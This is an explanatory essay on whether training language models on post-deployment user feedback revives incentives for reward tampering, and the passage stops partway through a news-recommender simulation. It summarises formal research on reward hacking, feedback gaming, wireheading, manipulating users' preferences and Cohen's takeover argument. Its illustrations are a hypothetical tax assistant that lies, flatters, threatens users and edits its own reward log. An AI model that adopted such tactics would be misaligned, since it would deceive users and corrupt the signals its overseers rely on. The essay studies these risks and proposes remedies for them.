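# Learning from user feedback after deployment, and whether it brings back the incentive to tamper with reward

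## How user feedback can become a reward signal again

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights in training and keep them fixed after release. When a model learns from user feedback after deployment, the developer instead collects ratings, clicks, edits or replies from users and trains the model further on them. This raises a concern from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Researchers in that field have long argued that a capable system may find it easier to influence whoever or whatever gives the reward than to do the job. A model that gets no reward from its users has no such reason to influence them, but retraining on their feedback may give it one.

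### From raw text to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions helpfully.

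Post-training gives a model a reward signal. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to update ChatGPT. Trainers present a prompt, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings may come from people, traditionally paid annotators, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs.

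Seen this way, the model is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and training adjusts the rule. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning the adjustment is

change in weights = α × r × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that response, r the reward and α a small step size. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make y more probable. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way, by an amount that grows with the size of the reward. Practical methods add refinements, such as subtracting the average reward so that only better-than-average responses become more probable. The reward is used to compute the update and need not appear in the model's input.

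During training, developers save checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that they can test and release. OpenAI's tests include automated exams, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by staff. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage. If it is satisfied with the results, it releases the checkpoint.

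From then on the weights do not change. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life of such a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still treated that sequence as the norm in November 2026. A user may press a thumbs-down button, and the company may store the click, but nothing runs the update rule, so the click never becomes a reward r. Corrections typed into a conversation do affect later answers, because the model rereads the conversation, but a conventional system discards that material when the request ends, as Hernández-Lobato (2026) points out in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*. A frozen model can still flatter or mislead people if training left it with those habits, but its users' approval cannot strengthen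 them.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about income tax, with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A user who works from the kitchen table asks whether part of the rent is deductible. Suppose also that the correct answer is no. The company closes the loop like this:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The user reads it and presses a button, or doesn't.
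3. Software converts the press into a score, say +1 or −1. The company may instead use the presses to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts ratings and can score answers nobody has rated.
4. A training run uses the scores to update the weights.
5. The company tests the result.
6. If the tests go well, it saves a new checkpoint for release.
7. The new checkpoint replaces the old one, and its answers collect the next round of ratings.

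Now suppose 40% of the users who rate an honest "no" give it a thumbs-up, while 80% of those who rate a mistaken "yes" do. The average scores are −0.2 for "no" and +0.6 for "yes". Each turn of the loop makes "yes" more likely, although nobody at the company wanted that and the model may have no information about the buttons. The tests in step 5 can detect the change only if someone thought to test for it.

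*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why developers would still want to train models on user feedback. The feedback is free, whereas annotators must be paid. Satisfied users are good for business. Ratings from individuals could also help a model adapt to each person's needs.

A live reward channel is a route by which events during a model's use become reward that updates the model then in use. If the company starts step 4 from the checkpoint that earned the ratings, the reward updates the same policy that produced the answers. If it returns to a base model and repeats the post-training with the ratings mixed in, the reward shapes a successor. OpenAI's account is closer to the second arrangement because it describes new post-training for each update, starting from a pretrained base model.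 The successor may inherit the same habits, but the link between action and reward is less direct.

### Hacking, tampering and gaming

Reward hacking means getting high reward in any way the designers did not intend. If the tax company adds up the thumbs-ups in each conversation, the assistant may learn to break one answer into six short messages to collect six thumbs-ups. The problem is the company's rule, since the users rate sincerely and the software counts correctly.

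In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, including the program that computes the score and the information the program receives. They exclude exploiting a badly written reward rule. Suppose the company also rewards the assistant for every form the tax office accepts, and reads the outcome from a log that the assistant can edit. If the assistant writes "accepted" beside a rejected form, it has tampered with its reward.

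The same researchers use the term "feedback tampering" for influence on the feedback that developers use to train or update the reward function. The tax assistant would be doing this if it warned users that a thumbs-down might delete their saved forms. The reward model would then learn from ratings that reflect users' fear of losing their work. Wireheading is the extreme case, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The assistant would be doing this if it got into the company's scoring server and set every score to the maximum, so that users' opinions no longer affected its reward.

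Feedback gaming is getting positive feedback from users through harmful methods such as deception, flattery or manipulation. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if these methods can get them to give positive feedback. The tax assistant games its feedback when it tells the user who works at the kitchen table that the rent is deductible. The user gives a thumbs-up right away, a year before the penalty notice arrives.

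Feedback gaming can be either tampering or ordinary hacking, and the line between them is not always clear. A lie about the rent corrupts the information on which the user bases the rating, much as the false log entry corrupts what the scoring program reads. A compliment that the user sees through and enjoys anyway is harder to classify. It may only exploit people's liking for compliments, which makes the thumbs-up a poor measure of good tax advice. Everitt and colleagues propose asking what the designers assumed when they expected the reward to track the intended task. An agent tampers with the reward function if it makes one of those assumptions fail.

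Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, observe that a more careful reward rule can fix ordinary reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward at all. They use "wireheading" to mean any manipulation of the measuring process, which includes much of what Everitt and colleagues call tampering.

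### How designs differ

User feedback can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, when the developer infers it from behaviour, such as keeping a suggested edit or coming back the next day. Implicit signals are plentiful and hard to fake out of politeness. But training on them rewards whatever produces the behaviour, and a user may come back because the answer was good or because it left the job half done.

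User feedback can change the model's weights or some stored text. In the broad sense, continual learning covers any lasting update to a system during deployment, whether to its weights, memory, instructions or tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term only for updates to weights, because a developer can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. With persistent memory, a system saves notes or other state and reads them in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. If the tax assistant writes "this client hates hearing no" in its notes, no update rule has run and the assistant has received no reward in the strict sense, but the note may still change what it tells the client next April.

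The delay between a user's reaction and the resulting model update ranges from months to minutes. OpenAI reported five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT over about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Some coding assistants are updated from user feedback every few hours. Researchers call it online reinforcement learning when a model acts and the resulting scores are soon used to update that same model. Hernández-Lobato proposes an even faster design, in which a small auxiliary network turns what a user supplies into adjustments to the main network and keeps revising them during the session. This design learns from facts and corrections rather than scores, but it suggests how short the delay could become.

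Faster updates leave less time for testing. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. After six months, its users are talking to a model that no evaluator has examined. Slower updates leave time to test the model between rounds, but they also mean that a model with a bad habit stays in public use for ten weeks before the next update can correct it.

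### Five conditions for the classic incentive

A live reward channel alone does not put a language model in the position of the scheming agents in the older literature. That position requires five conditions, and a real system can meet some but not others.

1. The feedback depends on people or machinery that the model's outputs can affect.
2. The feedback updates the model then in use.
3. Credit reaches beyond a single interaction, so that an answer given today can earn reward for what the user does next week.
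4. Something persists that can carry a strategy from one interaction to the next, such as the weights themselves or a file of notes.
5. The model represents the channel and acts in order to raise its reward.

A model can game feedback in simple ways if it can influence its raters and is updated while in use. Those two conditions are enough for the mistaken "yes" about the rent to spread through the tax assistant's answers. Gaming feedback over a longer period requires two further conditions. Suppose the assistant could earn better ratings all year by first teaching its users to distrust accountants, even though this would irritate some of them into giving a thumbs-down in January. Training can favour this strategy only if the later ratings count towards the January answers, and the assistant can carry it out only if something preserves the plan, or at least the disposition, until the spring.

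The fifth condition distinguishes wanting reward from having a habit that earns it. A habit is limited to the routes to reward that training happened to reinforce, but a model that wanted the reward might look for new ones, including the scoring server it had never touched in training.

The classic stories mostly assume all of this from the start. The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres pressed a lever to stimulate themselves and, as Everitt and colleagues recount, forgot to eat and sleep. The rat's own brain does the learning, and the rat remembers the lever from one press to the next. But it hardly needs to assign credit over long periods, because each press is rewarded immediately, and it doesn't need to understand electrodes.

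Later versions of the argument concern an agent that plans, instead of a rat. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) assume that a generally intelligent agent of this kind has an incentive to short-circuit its reward sensor. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that gives an agent control over its own observations, including its reward. The agent can get the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box, but averages less than 1 without it, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the box. This argument assumes that the agent continues to exist, adds up its future rewards and understands what the box would do.

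Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, assume an agent that understands more. It receives reward as evidence about its goal and has to work out what the reward stands for. One hypothesis is that reward means its makers are pleased with the state of the world, and another is that the sending of the reward is itself the goal. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that settles on it has reason to take control of how the reward is delivered. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen specifies that such an agent plans over the long term with a learned model of the real world and deliberately tests ideas about where reward comes from. This is a strong version of both the third and fifth conditions.

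Other treatments assume less. In the formal models of Everitt and colleagues, the agent learns while deployed, adds up reward over many time steps, and acts in the same world that computes the reward. But they don't specify how much it must understand. They count tampering as an instrumental goal, a means to reward, whenever the agent can tamper and doing so would raise the reward it observes. Africa and Ting likewise leave motive out of their conditions for wireheading. They hold that training favours it when the agent can influence the measurement, can keep doing so from round to round, and consistently gets more reward from manipulation than from honest work. Their last requirement is a useful addition to the five conditions, because a channel open to tampering does little harm if honest work earns as much reward. They do consider motive when they warn that a more capable model grading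 its own work might inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment, even if the grades earned it no reward.

The classic example closest to the tax assistant is a hypothetical personal assistant in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). It regularly asks how satisfied its user is and learns to maximise the reported satisfaction. Over time, it may shift the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, or simply towards giving high ratings. Such a shift takes many conversations, so learning to cause it seems to require assigning credit across them. But the paper argues that standard reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to tamper even when it considers only the feedback on its current action, provided the tampering takes effect before that feedback arrives.

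## What the formal models of reward tampering assume

Whether an agent has reason to tamper depends on what its actions can affect, what it maximises and how far ahead it counts reward. A mathematical model has to specify all three, so readers can check them against a product that learns from its users. Everitt and colleagues developed the most detailed model.

### A reward function inside the world

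Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers. In the standard version, the reward function is outside the world, so the agent's actions can't change it.

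Everitt and colleagues move it inside. They write the reward as R(S_t; Θ), where Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, and distinguish two rewards:

observed reward at time t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward at time t = R(S_t; Θ*)

Θ* holds the fixed settings that would encourage the task the designers have in mind. Θ_t holds the settings in force at time t, which can change from one step to the next because the user corrects them or the agent interferes. For the tax assistant, Θ* would score answers by whether they are right, while Θ_t might be a reward model the company fitted to last month's thumbs-ups. A standard agent maximises the observed reward because that is the only reward it receives.

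Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to find out whether an agent could gain reward by tampering. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark the agent's actions and rewards. Changing the reward function can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from an action through the reward function to a reward. Their model contains such a path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The designers want the agent to get its reward by improving the state of the world instead, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

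If there is no path, the agent cannot gain by influencing the reward function, but a path does not prove that it can gain, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum score, the agent gains nothing by tampering, even with all the arrows present. Similarly, an arrow from the tax assistant's answers to its users' later ratings does not prove that manipulating them would increase its reward, because that depends on the numerical values in the model.

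### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues supply some numbers in a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves around a board and pushes objects. The task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. The board holds one diamond and two rocks, and the observed reward at each step is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The right values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the two reversed. If it passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both. Stepping on either of two other squares flips the corresponding setting.

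Suppose the goal area has room for all three objects. Once the agent has finished moving things, it receives these rewards at every step:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, then brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond setting to +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward flips the switch. But even without any hacking, it gets twice as much reward by avoiding the user who would correct it as by accepting the correction.

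An earlier version of the gridworld started with the correct reward function and let the agent change it by pushing a word across the board. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a standard learning agent quickly learned to do this. Its observed reward was higher than that of an agent designed not to tamper, so a company that watched only the observed reward would have preferred it, even though it did much worse at collecting diamonds.

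### Where the reward is computed

The model by Everitt and colleagues covers training in which the agent acts to get reward in the same environment that computes the reward, a setup they say makes tampering possible. The clearest example is online reinforcement learning. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to offline training, where gathering data and learning are separate phases, but they left the details for later work.

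This remark explains why freezing a language model matters. During training, a model can tamper with whatever scores it, for instance by editing the tests that check its code. Once the model is frozen and deployed, the diagram has no path from its answers to a reward.

Training on user ratings restores the path that makes tampering possible, because the people who read the answers also determine the scores. The path still exists when a company collects ratings for ten weeks and only then trains a new checkpoint, but this separation of data collection from learning makes it an offline case, which the theory left unfinished. How much of the incentive to tamper returns depends on how the company turns the ratings into reward, and the proposed remedies show which choices matter.

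### Judging the future by today's reward function

A standard agent expects each future state to earn whatever the reward function pays at that time, so it gains by making the future reward function generous. With current-reward-function optimisation, an agent choosing at time k scores all future states with the settings in force at time k:

standard objective: sum over future t of R(S_t; Θ_t)

current-reward-function objective: sum over future t of R(S_t; Θ_k)

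No action at time k can alter Θ_k, and a later Θ that gives higher rewards adds nothing to the sum. But the agent's later choices will follow later values of Θ. If the agent takes this into account, it has reason to keep its present reward function so that its future actions serve the same end. In the gridworld, it leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the user, who would correct it, and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as if it would always follow the current Θ. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers the diamond as intended.

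The second version assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The first version also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Both versions assume that the agent can query the reward function to find out how it would score an imagined future.

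A company could partly meet this requirement by training a reward model on past ratings and keeping it fixed for a whole round of training. It can then query that reward model about any answer, and an answer gets no credit for its effect on the next reward model. This is close to the second version, and companies that train with reward models may achieve it without intending to prevent tampering.

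Raw ratings don't work this way, because the reward function is partly in users' heads. Nobody can query it about conversations that never took place, and users give their scores after the answer has affected them. The privacy assumption fails too, because the opinions that lead a user to press thumbs-down also affect what the user types next.

Even a fixed reward model can reflect the effects that earlier answers had on users. If last month's users gave a thumbs-up to the mistaken advice about rent, the reward model trained on their ratings has learned to score that advice highly.

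### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot steer

A different remedy lets the reward function keep changing but stops the agent from steering the changes. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it, and define two properties that the learning process might have.

A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to learn, on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

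P(R | history) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The agent uses its history of actions and observations to infer which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines the reward function R. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. What matters is what the child knows about the parents:

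- The parents certainly agree, but the child does not know on what. Asking either of them reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so the child can still influence the result.
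- The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it. The child can now choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.

Rigging can be wasteful as well as dishonest. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. But asking the father would have been better by one point under either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

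A riggable process can also give an agent reason not to learn. In a simulated version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Its reward function would remain an even mixture of the two careers as long as it asked neither, so it went straight to the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by that mixed reward function but −0.1 by the correct one. The agent in the diamond gridworld avoids its user for much the same reason.

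Near the end of the paper, Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". This is the paper's most important remark for products that learn from users, because a thumbs-down button that changes the reward model lets users modify the process at run time. The assistant could then steer what the reward model learns by influencing when users press the button.

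One way to make a process uninfluenceable is to base the reward on what people would have said under other circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging the note. Everitt and colleagues generalise this idea so that the agent predicts the reward function users would have produced if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Their design assumes that the agent can learn how users arrive at their feedback, and that users would arrive at it in the same way in the imagined world as in the real one.

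A company could approximate this by keeping some users on an old, fixed version of the assistant and training the reward model only on their ratings. The new version would never have talked to these users, so it could not have changed their tastes. But the company would give up most of its free feedback, including all feedback on the new version's answers.

An alternative is to treat ratings as evidence about the intended reward function Θ*, which the agent cannot alter. The designers must then specify how ratings relate to Θ*, including ratings from users the agent has already misled. They can't learn this relationship from data, because nobody observes Θ*. The tax company, for example, would have to know in advance how much to discount a thumbs-up from a user the agent has flattered.

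Neither design removes every unwanted incentive. An agent that wants to learn the right reward function still gains from more information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate its user to get it.

### Asking about an answer that the user did not get

In decoupled feedback, the agent takes one action and asks people for feedback on another, which it samples separately. Uesato and colleagues, who proposed the example of the assistant that shifts its user's preferences, built a training method on this idea.

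Suppose the tax assistant sends a user answer A and asks for a rating of answer B, and suppose A distorts the rating. Then

rating = merit of B + distortion caused by A

Because the system chose A and B independently, the distortion is on average the same for every B, so it raises the ratings of honest and dishonest answers equally. If A contains the threat that a thumbs-down might delete the user's saved forms, the threat is not reinforced, because the update applies to B. It can be reinforced only if it comes up as B, and a user who considers it only as a proposal will presumably disapprove.

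The method assumes that the distortion does not depend on which answer the system asks about. This is plausible when the agent tampers with a scoring server, since a corrupted server may inflate every score alike. It is less plausible for conversation, because a user must read answer B to rate it, and flattery and false claims affect the user when read. For example, the mistaken "yes" about the rent pleases the user whether the system gives it as advice or as a sample to rate.

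Implicit feedback is even harder to decouple. Programmers can only keep edits they were shown, so the company would have to ask them about hypothetical cases instead of recording what they do.

All these remedies mainly protect the reward function, or the way the agent learns it. A lie about the rent distorts the information that the user judges by, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In their gridworld for this problem, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over part of its camera's view. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. This works only if the reward function has accurate access to those beliefs. The tax company would need to find what the assistant's network represents about the law and score the assistant by that.

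### When the reward function is the user's mind

Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended reward function exists and stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the reward function depends on the user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same event may then be good according to the user's earlier reward function and bad according to the later one.

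Their main example is a system that can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob values each step without such content at +10 and each step with it at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further content at +100 and its absence at −100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, constant exposure over H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone earns 10H. Leaving him alone earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but exposure earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step.

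Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which one irreversible step changes the user. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, influencing the user becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. They measure influence against how the user's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

The result also depends on which version of Bob does the judging. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to the case above, because such systems add up clicks as users make them. They compare the usual training of language models on human preferences to a rule under which the final Bob judges everything, since annotators rate an answer after reading it. Under that rule, the system gains by converting Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted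 Bob approves of his own conversion.

If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company collected its data, a system whose reward model is fitted once and kept will work to keep him one. The company might still think it has chosen the safer-sounding option of letting the initial Bob judge everything. Refitting the reward model may not help, because Bob may ask for more of the same. Similarly, if the tax assistant has taught its users to distrust accountants, they may say in a new survey that they like answers that criticise accountants.

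Carroll and colleagues examine eight possible objectives, and none works well in every case. The most careful one permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the user could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. They also describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman off the couch, and once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, although most people would probably approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. Researchers can use the mathematics to find influence on users, but they need a judgement from outside the model to decide whether that influence is manipulation.

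### An agent that investigates its own reward

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen recounts a thought experiment that he and his colleagues use to show how an agent might come to prefer controlling its reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent could form two hypotheses about its goal, a high number on the box or a high number in the camera's view. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. A rise in reward would fit only the second hypothesis.

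Cohen's follow-up essay counts six assumptions behind the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would cause a catastrophe. In plain terms, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
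4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. An agent with enough freedom of action can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to take over its reward, and the last two make it likely to succeed even if people resist. According to the University of Oxford, where Cohen worked, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

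Critics have mostly questioned whether training produces an agent of this sort. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes that the usual training methods for language models produce one, which raises the separate question of what goals trained models have. Cohen replies that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably need to compare hypotheses about what leads to reward, because it would otherwise fail at certain tasks. This reply is stronger for an agent that has to navigate an unfamiliar environment than for an assistant that can answer tax questions well without considering where its reward comes from.

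Another response is to accept the argument and look for designs that violate one of its assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss several, including agents that imitate people and agents that maximise only immediate reward, and have concerns about all of them. A common safeguard for language models is to penalise a model during reinforcement learning for behaving very differently from its earlier version. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this may not restrain an advanced agent. The earlier version only predicts how people would behave, and in unfamiliar situations it must assign some probability to behaviour that no trustworthy person would choose. They think today's systems are too weak to show the failure in full.

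### What retraining in batches changes

The models differ in how much they need from the conditions for the classic incentive. All of them assume that the agent's outputs can affect the feedback. They part ways on the next three conditions:

| Model | Does feedback update the system in use? | Does credit reach beyond one interaction? | What persists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Yes, in the online case they model | Yes, reward adds up over many steps | The agent and the altered reward function |
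| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, the agent learns its reward function as it acts | Not necessarily, since one question can settle the reward function | The learned reward function |
| Carroll and colleagues | Not required | Three steps in Bob's case if he judges as he goes, one if the final Bob judges | The user's changed mind |
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes, as evidence about the goal | Yes, the agent plans over the long term | The agent and what it learned from its tests |

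Suppose the tax company collects ratings for ten weeks, then trains a new checkpoint using the rating each answer received as its score. The weights stay fixed during those weeks, so the assistant doesn't learn while it is talking to users. Everitt, Armstrong, Cohen and their colleagues assume that it does. Starting each round of training from the checkpoint whose answers were rated partly restores this assumption, with each round acting as one very long time step.

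Scoring each answer separately breaks the assumption that rewards add up over time. If the assistant teaches users in January to distrust accountants, that could still raise its ratings in April, but the January answers get no credit for the increase. This protection depends on how the company assigns credit. A company that trained weekly on each user's total satisfaction would lose it, even though it still trained in batches. Some training procedures that appear to score each answer alone can also reward such influence indirectly.

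The formal models also assume that agents find the best available policy, or come close to it. An AI system trained on ratings may never try the manipulation that would earn the most reward, in which case training won't reinforce it.

Retraining in batches does not prevent an answer from influencing the user's rating, because the user still reads the answer before rating it, as in the case where the final Bob judges. That case can arise even if the system doesn't learn during use, has no memory, and is trained in a way that assigns credit only within a single exchange.

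## Whether judging one interaction at a time removes the incentive to influence users

Researchers call training myopic if it credits an output only with its immediate reward. Myopic training is the strongest reason for calm about slow manipulation, such as the tax assistant's campaign against accountants. The two objectives for an action at time t are

ordinary: r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

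myopic: r_t

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a version of the point with causal influence diagrams. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling every later state and reward, while a myopic agent can gain only by controlling the present ones.

The proof covers the objective inside a training run. A company also decides which runs to keep, which settings to use and what to count as a reward, and later effects may influence those decisions.

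### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied how such decisions can undo the protection. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

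The paper distinguishes between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and it is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. Myopic training hides the incentive to influence users but does not remove it, because users who distrust accountants would still give the tax assistant better ratings.

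A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is not capable enough or had too little data, so good behaviour does not prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for A removes all the randomness from B at the next step. (The paper's introduction and methods section number the two targets in opposite orders, so letters are safer.)

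Krueger and colleagues do not calculate how much error the trick adds, but it can be worked out simply. If a number has mean zero and variance v, a constant prediction c has an expected squared error of v + c². The variance of A is 1. The paper does not give the variance of B, so this calculation assumes it is also 1.

| Prediction for A | Expected error on A now | Expected error on B at the next step | Total |
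|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | about 1.25 | 0 | about 1.25 |

The trick adds about 0.25 to the loss now and reduces the later loss by 1. It would lower the total loss for any variance of B above 0.25, but a learner has an incentive to use it only if its updates take the later loss into account. An update that uses only the current error pushes the prediction for A back towards zero, because the next value of B does not enter the calculation.

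Learners passed this test under plain training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an automated way of tuning training runs. It trains many learners side by side and, after a fixed interval, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict a high value for A has a smaller error on B, so the procedure tends to copy it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function was the same.

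### A game against one's past self

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Each defection adds 1/2 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 1 at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers want the agent to defect, because an agent that ignores the future would do so.

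With the discount factor γ set to zero, plain training almost always produced defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation, provided the population was large and the interval short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

One of the two explanations the researchers propose is that an outer loop, meaning a procedure that selects or adjusts the learners from outside, may evaluate them over a longer period than their own updates cover. Cooperation appeared when the outer loop added up reward over several steps, but disappeared when it counted only one step.

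The other explanation is correlation. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so good rewards tend to follow its cooperation. This can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs with γ at zero. This failure occurred only when the agent started with an invented memory of a bad defection and a first state of cooperation. Without that contrived start, the agent always learned to defect.

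Something similar could happen with user ratings. Users who have heard many attacks on accountants may be more satisfied with the tax assistant in general, and they may also keep hearing such attacks. Training on their raw ratings would then reward the latest attack for satisfaction that earlier ones created.

Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's action goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

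### Simulated readers and viewers

The same paper simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increases that type's interest in similar articles, and types that like what they see visit more often. A small network learns to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without copying the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

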